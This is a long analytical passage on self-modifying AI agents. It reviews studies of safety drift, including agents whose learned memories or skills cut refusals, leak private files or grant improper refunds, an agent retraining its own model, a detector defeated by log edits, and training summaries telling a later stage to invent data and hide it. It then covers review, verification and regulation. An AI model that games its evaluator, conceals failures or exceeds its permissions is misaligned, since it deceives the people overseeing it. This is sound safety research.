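A score can also measure its target accurately but leave out something else that matters. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of agents before and after they improved themselves, and called any unintended harmful drift "misevolution". In one experiment, AFlow, a method that rearranges the steps in which an agent works, ran for 20 rounds on programming exercises with the model Qwen2.5-72B. Afterward, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%, and fulfilled 83.1%, up from 54.4%.

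The new workflow looks harmless. It writes three solutions independently and combines them in a final step, which is a sensible way to solve programming exercises. But the final step favoured detailed solutions, so it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless imitation that only printed messages. The original agent already complied with more than half the requests, and the workflow weakened this safeguard further. A score that included refusals would have revealed the change.

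### Lessons that made agents less safe

Memory can have the same effect without any search over control code. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds, saving strategies as it went. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this practice, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. With those strategies, it carried out the harmful request in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

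The strategies came from ordinary software repairs. One plausible explanation is that a long list of advice on completing coding tasks pushes the model to complete the next task, whatever it is. Adding a line that told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought refusals back up to 66.9%. This supports the explanation, but the recovery was only partial, so the kind of over-reliance on memory that one instruction can correct accounts for only part of the fall.

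The team also studied agents that learn from feedback. A simulated customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the decline and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

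This was one simulated service with ten test questions, so the timing could easily differ in another run, but the mechanism is more general. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which repeats the memory and tool tests, describes agents that store attempts with good feedback and later retrieve the ones that most resemble a new request. An agent that stored one generous refund can therefore retrieve it whenever a customer complains.

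Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves to test how readily stronger models follow such lessons. Each of their 40 cases, drawn from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, paired a record of past actions and feedback with a new request that called for a different response. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to stay calm and breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none of the tested models ever did. GPT-5 was the most resistant and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least, although Gemini was a strong model in other ways. Because people wrote the records, the results don't show how often an agent would build a misleading history on its own.

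A memory can also become less safe by losing entries. Suppose the agent that prepares software releases has a rule in its memory to get approval before publishing. The rule prevents a rare disaster but seldom helps to finish a release. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a memory which keeps entries according to task performance will gradually drop such rules, and that later versions of the agent will have no record that they existed. A reviewer who looks only for bad entries would miss this loss.

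Saved tools also carry mistakes forward. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task of each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks a compressed archive. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as an archive built to place files where they don't belong. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new setting required.

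An agent that wrote a new tool for each task might make the same mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that self-modification makes a model write worse code. But a fault in a saved tool affects every later task that uses it. An agent may also reuse a saved tool for a purpose it doesn't suit. One agent wrote a program to remove personal details from customer records and later used it on medical records. The program removed names and telephone numbers but left ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

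Agents were even less careful with other people's code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and offered them as possible tools, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of them. With an instruction to check each project's safety first, that model refused 69.0%.

Most of the models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, followed unsafe skills from the task that produced them to later, innocent tasks. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that automatically sends private configuration files to a team's server, and to save it as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard set-up on a new copy of the project. The agent finds the saved skill and writes a script that sends that person's private files to an outside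 address. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

For harm to spread in this way, the agent has to save the unsafe procedure, retrieve it later and follow it. Mao and colleagues recorded each step separately. They built 25 sequences of 21 tasks each, which alternated groups of malicious and harmless tasks and ended with three harmless ones. They first checked that an agent without the skill library stayed safe on the harmless tasks. Then, after each task in a sequence, they erased everything except the library. Any later harm on the harmless tasks therefore had to come through the saved skills.

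The study covered 21 combinations of agent and learning method, using Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final session. In the OpenClaw runs used to test a remedy, the agent without the remedy loaded an unsafe skill in 35.3% of the final tasks and caused harm in 21.3%. Learning increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of the 21 combinations. It also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15, so a developer who compared the methods by usefulness alone would have seen mostly improvement.

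These rates don't estimate the danger in everyday use, because nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were attacks and the team built the sequences around three patterns it had already found to cause trouble. All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the study doesn't show how often the strongest current models would fail. It does show that one unsafe success can still affect an agent after the request that led to it is over. The earlier experiment with coding strategies shows that safety can decline even without an attack.

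In all three patterns, the saved procedure lacks a distinction that mattered when the agent first did the work. A harmful procedure gets an ordinary label, a skill meant for some files is applied to others, or a later task that needs one step of a procedure triggers the whole chain. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes the general point that experience can lose its context and constraints when an agent turns it into a reusable instruction. An improver that prefers short, general skills would presumably make this loss more common.

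### Access to the model itself

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an agent that went beyond its scaffold and retrained the model. Irregular used the same open model to run a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language, and at the start it got every test question wrong.

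The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training software and the deployment system. It concluded that the model was causing the problem, trained it further and deployed the result. The application and later sessions of the agent then both ran on the new model.

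Retraining was a reasonable answer to the request as stated, because the model had never seen the invented language. Adding a guide to the language to the application's prompt might also have worked, without changing the weights. Agents were less likely to propose training when there was a clear fix within the application, and more likely to when they had access to the weights and training tools. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole replacement less reliably.

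A model retrained to fix one fault can change in other ways too. In Irregular's experiments, a retrained model could learn sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had previously learned. These changes affected every service that used the model.

This matters for any argument that relies on frozen weights. In most of the systems described so far, the agent can't change the weights because a company hosts the model or the experimenters provided no training tools. An agent on a self-hosted model may have access to both the weights and the tools. Whether the weights stay frozen then depends on the agent's current permissions, and a developer who adds a training program for some other purpose can unknowingly let the agent change them.

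### Dispositions of the model

Some failures begin with what the model tends to write, before any search has rewarded it. In 2023, the STOP team tested this with an improver that ran generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. The team asked for 10,000 separate revisions of this first improver and counted how many appeared to run code outside the sandbox. The rate was 0.42% for GPT-4 and 0.12% for GPT-3.5. A written warning made no significant difference. These figures are approximate because the count came from a simple text search.

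A rate of 0.42% is small for one edit but less so for a long search. If each edit has a probability p of removing a restriction, the probability that at least one of n independent edits does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.0042 and n = 150, the result is about 47%. Most such edits would probably disappear, since nothing favours them. But if running outside the sandbox makes a program faster and the evaluator rewards speed, the search will tend to keep any such edit it finds. A weak tendency in the model and a flaw in the score can therefore combine to cause a failure that neither would often cause alone. The rates come from models that developers have long since replaced, and current models could be better or worse.

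More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's training runs. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises reports that the company released in September. When an agent's conversation grows too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes included instructions to hide a problem. One agent could not find the historical figures for a financial model, so in its summary it proposed making up reasonable ones and not mentioning this unless the user asked. The model often followed such instructions when it continued from the summary.

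OpenAI's monitoring flagged this behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. These figures don't measure how often the models deceive in normal use. Such a summary usually lasts for only one task, so it would change the scaffold only if the agent saved the same instruction in its permanent memory. According to OpenAI, training can reward a model for hiding failures, and an instruction to keep hiding them then helps the model keep the reward.

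OpenAI found a stranger set of 27 summaries from an unreleased model related to Astra. They contained instructions that resembled an outsider's attempt to hijack the agent. One contained a false security alert and an instruction to ignore the developer, but the next stage treated the text as suspicious and carried on. Another contained an instruction to answer in under 30 words with no sources. The next stage followed it, replied to a request for a literature review with a 23-word refusal, and got no credit. Because that instruction made the agent fail, it is hard to see as part of a plan. When OpenAI regenerated the full summaries, the behaviour did not return.

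### Which failures show intent?

Here, an agent acts with intent if it chooses an action because of a result it expects, such as keeping a user from learning about a mistake. Most of the recorded failures have a simpler explanation than intent.

| Failure | Main cause | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the markers for tool use | Poor score | Uncertain; the edit broke an instruction, but selection by score could explain why it came out on top |
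| Ignoring limits on calls in STOP | Poor score | None needed; programs without limits scored better |
| Writing task hints into the scaffold | Poor score | Uncertain; breaking an instruction does not reveal the reason |
| A workflow that refuses less | Poor score, because it left out safety | None needed |
| Unnecessary refunds, fewer refusals and reused unsafe skills | Harmful lesson | None needed; the agent followed what it had saved |
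| Retraining the shared model | Excess access | None beyond an attempt to complete the task |
| Dropping the sandbox setting | Disposition of the model | Not shown; the model gave efficiency as its reason |
| Summaries that hide mistakes | Disposition, probably encouraged by training | The text states an aim to conceal |

The summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol are the strongest evidence, because the model wrote down what the next stage should keep from the user. They show an intention to conceal a particular mistake, but not a lasting aim that the model pursues across unrelated tasks. The stated reasons in STOP are weaker evidence in either direction. A model that writes "for efficiency" beside a removed restriction may be giving the real reason, or repeating a phrase that often accompanies such edits in the code it learned from. Zelikman and colleagues call the model's intent "ill-defined" and don't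 pursue the question further.

Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the main Darwin Gödel Machine runs, and describe the edits as mostly attempts to improve coding. Version 114 is consistent with this, since an agent can defeat a detector without a malicious aim. The finding is also limited to agents that used 2024 models and worked on a narrow task in a sandbox.

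An experiment could help explain why the markers were removed in version 114. Researchers could give the same agent the same code many times, sometimes with a score that depends on the markers and sometimes with one that ignores them, and tell it which applies. If it removes the markers equally often in both conditions, it probably just prefers the other log format. If it removes them mainly when they affect the score, it is responding to the evaluator. Agents hacked the objective more often when they could read the detector's code, which suggests that at least some of the edits were responses to the evaluator.

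## Can people still review and contain a system that edits itself?

After version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated its detector, the research team could find and read the edit responsible. By contrast, retraining a model can change billions of numbers at once, and a reader couldn't tell from a list of those changes how the model will now behave. Self-modifying scaffolds are therefore easier to oversee than retrained models at first, but this advantage shrinks as agents make more edits, write more complicated code or gain access to the tests used to evaluate them.

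### What a scaffold edit leaves behind

Programmers track changes with version control, software that shows which lines differ between two versions, records when each change was made and can restore an earlier version. It works on scaffolds because they are text and code. If the release agent described earlier saves the line "skip approval when the reviewer is slow", an overseer can see the new line, find the session that produced it and delete it.

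Edits to control code take longer to read but can still be manageable. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps. In the paper's test, the system made one edit that added 177 lines and deleted one, across three files. A programmer who knew OpenClaw could probably read that in under an hour.

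Systems can also undo edits automatically. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s, which kept an edit only while the system continued to earn reward faster than before. That rule would keep the line about slow reviewers, because the agent earns more by publishing on time. People therefore also need to be able to undo edits that increase reward.

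MOSS returns to the last working version if a new one fails to run properly. After each switch to a new version, a supervising program outside the agent checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds, and the switch becomes final after three passes in a row. The checks test, for example, whether the program is running and responding, so they would catch a crash but not a version that runs smoothly and ignores its users' instructions.

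A rollback may also leave some damage in place. MOSS keeps the agent's memory, past sessions and login details in separate storage that the old and new versions share, so that users don't lose their history. If a faulty version writes a bad lesson there, the restored version will read it. Rolling back the agent also doesn't withdraw a release it has already published.

### More edits than people can read

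Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each makes 20 lasting edits a day. Reviewing those 1,000 edits at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people.

If reviewers read a random 5%, the work falls to a little over eight hours. But if two of the 1,000 edits are harmful, the chance that the reviewers see neither is

(950/1000) × (949/999) ≈ 0.90.

Reading somewhat more edits doesn't help much. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two harmful edits, reviewers must read about 684 edits, which takes 114 hours. To have the same chance of finding both, they must read about 949. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful edit they read. If they recognise only 70%, they will miss at least one of the two about half the time, even if they read every edit.

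Reviewers are much more likely to catch harmful edits if they know where to look. Suppose 50 of the edits change what an agent is allowed to do, and each harmful edit has an 80% chance of being among them. Reading those 50 takes the same eight hours as reading the random sample, but the chance of missing both harmful edits falls from 90% to 4%.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, sort edits in a similar way, though for a different purpose. Their system has small frozen models improve their own agents, and it treats prompt edits as low-risk and control-code edits as high-risk:

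1. The model revises the prompt until a round raises the score on validation tasks by no more than one percentage point.
2. It then studies recent failures and proposes a change to the control code, such as a more reliable way to extract answers.
3. The system runs the old and new versions on the same freshly drawn validation tasks, and keeps the new one only if score(new) > score(old) + 0.02.
4. After an accepted change, the model goes back to revising the prompt.

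Across four benchmarks, two Qwen models proposed 306 changes to control code. Of these, 271 ran and 187 passed the validation test. Nearly all of the 84 that ran but failed the test had brought no improvement. In one case, a model rewrote a working procedure to check its answers but left out information that the task required. The new version ran without errors but was clearly less accurate, so a reviewer who looked only for crashes would have missed the problem.

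However, "risk" in PACE means lost accuracy. The line about slow reviewers is only text, so it would count as low-risk even though it lets the agent publish without permission. A company trying to prevent harm would have to sort edits by what each one allows the agent to do. It also shouldn't let the agent sort them, since a mislabelled edit could then skip review.

Combining edits also reduces the number of decisions. MOSS collects stretches of conversation that went badly, eight by default, and produces one new version to fix them all. If each of the 50 agents asked for approval once a day, people would face 50 decisions instead of 1,000, although each decision would cover more code.

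### Harmless edits that combine badly

Reviewers who read every edit can still miss a problem if they judge each edit separately. Suppose the release agent adds a rule that marks an approval request as "closed" after a day without a reply, so that old requests don't pile up. A week later, another edit lets it publish any release whose request is closed, on the assumption that reviewers close requests by approving them. Each edit looks routine, but together they let the agent publish a release without approval if no one replies within a day.

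In the example of 50 agents, each agent's 20 daily edits form 190 pairs, or 9,500 pairs a day across all agents. Reviewing each pair for ten minutes would take almost 1,600 hours, not counting interactions with earlier days' edits or combinations of three or more.

It is more practical to test the whole edited agent. MOSS does this by replaying tasks that went badly:

1. A background scan looks for weak answers in past conversations, and users can flag others.
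2. A model scores the original answers on four to seven points per task. The list of points then stays fixed.
3. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, diagnoses the problem, plans a repair and edits the code. Separate runs of a coding agent review the plan and the edit.
4. Isolated copies of the new version, without the user's data, attempt the same tasks several times.
5. If the scores have improved enough, MOSS notifies the user and waits for permission to switch.

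Replay can expose faults that appear only when the parts run together, such as two pieces of code acting in the wrong order, but only if the replayed tasks trigger them. For the release agent, those tasks would have to include a reviewer who stayed silent for more than a day.

Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on four auditing tasks, with OpenClaw running on DeepSeek V3.2. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round, still below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75. The failures MOSS worked from came from the same four tasks, so the result shows that it could repair faults it had seen, but not that the repair was harmless elsewhere. Part of the edit stops the agent from combining several lookups in one command, which helped with these audits but might hinder other tasks.

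The test also left out the user's decision, because the researchers had the system consent automatically. In ordinary use, the agent tells the user that a new version is ready and usually runs the installation command once the user agrees. Users can ask for the plans, code changes and scores, but those who don't read code will depend on the agent's summary. An agent that misdescribed an edit, or ran the command without being asked, could defeat this safeguard. Approval would be safer if users gave it through a channel the agent can't use.

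### Keeping the tests out of reach

An agent that can edit its own tests can pass them by making them easier. The usual safeguard is to store the evaluator where the agent has no write permission, as *Self-Harness* does. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, argues that permissions and sandboxes also belong in the infrastructure around an agent, where they apply regardless of what the agent writes in its own scaffold. MOSS partly follows this approach, because a fixed program controls the order of the steps and when the process ends, while the coding agent works within each step.

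Write-protecting an evaluator doesn't protect the evidence it uses. Version 114 changed the logs that the detector read without changing the detector itself. An evaluator is safer if it collects its own evidence, for example by having the operating system record each tool call instead of relying on the agent's code.

Some agents still need to write tests, because they find faults that their developers didn't foresee. A possible compromise is to let the tests only become stricter. The agent may add a test but can't delete or loosen one. If A(t) is the set of agent versions that would pass the tests at time t, then

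A(t+1) ⊆ A(t),

so any version that passes tomorrow's tests would also have passed today's. The drawback is that a mistaken test stays until a person removes it, and it may block useful changes in the meantime.

The rule also has to cover how the tests run. For example, the isolation script for the flaky test could weaken that test without changing the test's code.

### Measuring how far an agent has drifted

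An agent's behaviour can move a long way from what people approved even if every edit passes its tests. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, therefore compare each new answer with the model's first answer, so that small changes add up. Their Goal Drift Index (GDI) combines four measures of the difference:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

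The last term compares the overall pattern of recent answers with the original pattern. The researchers chose the weights using a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer satisfies none of its stated constraints, or if the system predicts too high a risk of losing earlier gains.

Sahoo and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. Average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 on programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 on mathematics, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 on questions that test truthfulness. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. However, the model revised its answers, not its scaffold, and there was no comparison run without the safeguards, so the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards prevented anything. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that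 settled on a stable result.

Another problem with the formula is that even the largest possible change in meaning adds only 0.38 to the index, which isn't enough to stop the process by itself. The sentences "I published the release after approval" and "I published the release without approval" would probably get almost identical scores, while a harmless switch from paragraphs to tables would count as drift. It would be more useful to track what the release agent does, such as the share of its releases that a reviewer approved. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing against the original can't reveal a problem the original already had.

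### Checking edits against rules before they load

A proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases that no one has tested. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) applies this idea in ext, a scaffold developed at the University of Texas at Austin. An agent using ext can write policies for its own work, such as one for when to shorten a long conversation. Before a policy loads, a program called a verifier must prove that the policy satisfies specified rules.

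This is a much more modest use of proof than the Gödel machine's, because the verifier has to prove only that a change obeys the rules, not that it is useful. People can check usefulness with ordinary tests.

In the demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 built a server for a social network similar to Mastodon, with a limit of 100,000 tokens of context. Claude Code normally ends a session if the context fills up again immediately after being shortened, and this happens three times in a row. With ext, the agent could set its own policy for shortening the context, and the timing of the shortening determined whether the build finished. Wang and Akella ran each set-up only once. They examined how useful such policies are and did not test whether the verifier would stop a harmful one.

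Proofs can also help with changes to permissions. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, a research note from NVIDIA, argues that human review of permissions breaks down at the scale of agents. A basic check asks whether new permissions stay within an approved limit. A program called a solver looks for an action x such that

new permissions allow x, and the limit forbids x.

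The new permissions are within the limit if no such action exists, however long and complicated those permissions are. If one exists, the solver can output it as a concrete example for a person to examine. A similar check on the release agent's complete scaffold could find the route from a closed request to an unapproved release, if someone had written the rule that publication requires approval.

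The ext verifier is inspired by eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system after an automatic safety check. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* that this check rejects some safe programs because it can't always establish what the programmer had good reason to expect. Huang (2025), in *ePass*, also describes the check as sometimes too restrictive. If the ext verifier does the same, an agent would have to use tokens to rewrite a sound policy until it passed.

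A program can also pass the verifier's check and then call code that the verifier never examined. For this reason, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argue that checking programs before they load isn't enough, and that the system also needs protection while they run. Similarly, an agent's policy might satisfy every rule and still call a faulty tool.

Cost used to be a strong objection to formal proof, but it is weakening. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A computer can check the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read. People still have to read the properties and decide whether they are the right ones.

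### Do safeguards slow improvement?

Some safeguards help a system improve itself more effectively. When Ling and colleagues removed PACE's validation test for control code, Qwen3.5-9B's score on IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions, fell from 76.1% to 72.3%. When they kept the test but raised the required gain from two points to five, the score was 75.2%, probably because the stricter test rejected some useful edits. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, removing the test lowered the score by less than a point. A stronger model might benefit less from the test, since it would presumably propose fewer bad edits.

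Safeguards against misuse can make a system less useful, though the loss may be small. *EvoSafeHarness* (Xiao, 2026) describes a search that designs safeguards for a particular frozen model and type of work. On one benchmark, the safeguards reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 10.0%, while usefulness fell by 3.3 points. Safeguards that suit one model may block too much legitimate work by another, so a developer who changes the model may have to adjust them.

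Checks also use computation, as the token counts in *The RSI Tax* showed, but waiting for people probably causes the longest delays. An agent that needs 24 minutes for an edit can make 20 in an eight-hour day. If each edit builds on the one before and approval takes two hours, the agent can make only three. It could keep working on a separate copy while it waits, but reviewers would then have a larger change to check. Companies will be tempted to approve edits automatically, as Cai and colleagues did in their test, although the delay also gives people time to notice a problem.

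### Can rules express what people care about?

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed all the tests, presumably because nobody had thought to test something so basic. A proof that it returned answers quickly would not have ruled this out either.

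Some requirements are easy to state completely. Lorica's example is lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. Other requirements are harder to state. In the SAHOO experiment, the model never broke the rules for programming and mathematics, such as requiring valid code, but it broke the rules for truthfulness 170 times, including 91 cases of invented information and 48 of overconfidence. Sahoo and colleagues note that many ethical properties are difficult to write as constraints at all.

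The release agent needs both kinds of rule. A verifier can check that every release has a reviewer's signature, but not that the reviewer read the release or that the agent described it fairly. Formal rules are therefore most useful for limiting what an agent can do, while people judge the changes that those limits can't settle. One way to divide the work is to match the approval to the possible harm:

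| Edit | Check before it loads | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact in memory | Automatic search for instructions or changes to permissions | No one in advance; people read a sample and can delete entries |
| A new tool with no extra access | Replay of past tasks in an isolated copy | The evaluator, with automatic rollback |
| Control code, or anything that gives the agent more access | Replay, and proof that existing limits still hold | A person, through a channel the agent can't use |
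| The evaluator, the limits or the approval process | Tests written by people | People only; the agent may suggest changes |

The first row is the hardest to get right, because an instruction can look like a fact. An automatic search might reject "skip approval when the reviewer is slow" but accept "reviewers rarely object when a release goes out before they reply". The second sentence might be true, but an agent under pressure to meet a deadline could still treat it as a reason to skip approval.

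## Do safety frameworks and laws notice a change in scaffolding?

Even if a company checks each edit, someone still has to judge how dangerous the whole agent has become. AI companies have written safety frameworks for this purpose, and several governments have passed laws. Most of these rules start with the model. A company tests a new model, estimates what harm it could do, and chooses safeguards.

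Suppose a company tests a model in March, using the best agent it has. The agent can't break into a well-defended network by itself, so the company releases the model without extra protection against cyberattacks. Over the summer the agent improves its own tools and memory, and by September it can break in. The March result no longer describes the agent in use, but nobody has retrained the model, so no training run prompts a new test.

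### What three companies have promised

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that companies already test their models with good scaffolds, and that the weakness is in when they retest them. Three documents show how far this is true: the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's framework is older, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it is still the foundation of the company's approach.

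| Company | Scaffolding in the tests | What prompts a new assessment | Does a stronger agent with the same weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mention | The calendar, every three to six months; also a significantly more capable or riskier model | In the next regular report, probably; sooner, unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolds like those people will probably build with the model | The first outside release of a new model; a later version with materially greater capabilities | No clear trigger |
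| OpenAI | The best scaffolds available at the time | A new frontier model, a much stronger agent, or a significant change in how an existing model is deployed | Yes, if the company considers the change large enough |

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover all its public models and some internal ones. The reports must include capability tests, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require those tests to use the newest scaffold. A report can also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the public might wait about seven months to read about an improvement.

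Some of Anthropic's rules depend on what a model does rather than how it was made. Reports must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which would include an old model if a better scaffold made it good enough for that work. Automation that doubles the pace of AI progress can also meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research, whether the gains come from weights or scaffolds. METR's October estimate of 1.9 is close to that, although the policy also requires signs that progress will accelerate further.

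Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a different Anthropic rule, which calls for reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current document includes that wording only in its history of changes, under October 2024. The old rule suited scaffolds better in one respect, because it made improvements after training an explicit reason to test again.

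Their account fits Google DeepMind more closely. The company checks for a material change in capability when it finishes a post-training run (further training after the main run). It defines a model by its training and treats later checkpoints as versions of it, so the September agent is neither a new model nor a new version. Google DeepMind does monitor its models after release and can test more often if progress is faster than expected. It also expects any acceleration of AI research to come from models combined with workflows, and can use its own rate of progress as evidence of that acceleration. A better scaffold might therefore show up in the company's research results before anyone tested it.

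OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering the September agent. It applies to any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that this clause leaves much to the company's discretion. They don't discuss another clause that fits scaffolds at least as well. It covers significant changes in the deployment of an existing model, such as major new features, if they make the earlier assessment out of date.

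However, both clauses work best when someone decides to launch a new agent or feature. An agent that makes 20 small edits a day may never prompt such a decision. OpenAI would have to compare the agent with the version it last assessed, since no single edit would look significant.

### What happened to the safety margin?

A company can also prepare for later improvements by leaving a margin when it first tests a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to estimate how large those improvements might be. They asked how much more training computation would have produced the same gain, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

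CEG = C′/C.

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the training computation an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score. If a tool lets a model perform as well as one trained with five times the computation, the CEG is 5.

The estimates cover several kinds of improvement, some of which involve a little extra training:

| Improvement | Where it helped | CEG | Cost of each use, compared with before |
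|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible solutions | Short programming problems | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | No increase |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times |

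Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments on models that are now old, and had too little data to estimate the gains from two of the scaffolding methods. Most of the gains are also specific to one kind of task. A calculator, for example, can make a small model as good as a much larger one at arithmetic, but not at other tasks.

The paper recommended a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in models trained with 10²⁶ operations. If later scaffolds could provide a CEG of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might eventually acquire the same ability, so protection should begin there.

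Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold buffer. This is smaller than the gain from LATS on programming problems, if the buffer is read as a multiple of training computation. But a buffer only has to cover improvements that the tests did not include, so a company that already tests with a good agent needs a smaller one.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how further research would affect a model's performance, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. A later paper, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, also found too little data and serious problems with CEG as a measure. One important unknown was how improvements combine. Two improvements with a CEG of 5 each would give 25 together if their effects multiplied, but much less if they fixed the same mistakes.

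Companies now rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its danger levels, in case a model reaches a danger level before the next assessment. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. These approaches can adapt to new evidence, but they give no numerical margin, so outsiders can't easily check whether the margin would cover a few months of scaffold edits.

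### Laws that measure training

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. All three laws use training computation to determine which models need special attention. The two American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk".

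Editing a scaffold adds nothing to these totals, so a better scaffold can't move a smaller model past the threshold. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model on other grounds, including its autonomy and the tools it can use.

According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or materially modified frontier model. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is big enough to require a new report. A company could count scaffold changes among these modifications, but the law doesn't clearly require it to.

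SB 53's rules on harm are broader. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A developer therefore couldn't escape responsibility for the September agent just by blaming its scaffold. But these rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

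Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The state depends on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general to suspect a violation, and a gradual change inside a private scaffold would be hard for any of them to spot.

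European rules treat a model's original developer and outside developers differently. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that only builds a scaffold uses no training computation, so it stays below this threshold even if its agent is far more capable than the original developer's.

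The original developer has continuing duties. OpenAI has committed to updating its report on a model covered by the EU law if further training, a serious incident, or the model's use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially undermines the earlier judgement of risk. The integration clause could cover the September agent if OpenAI had built it. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but can skip this if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

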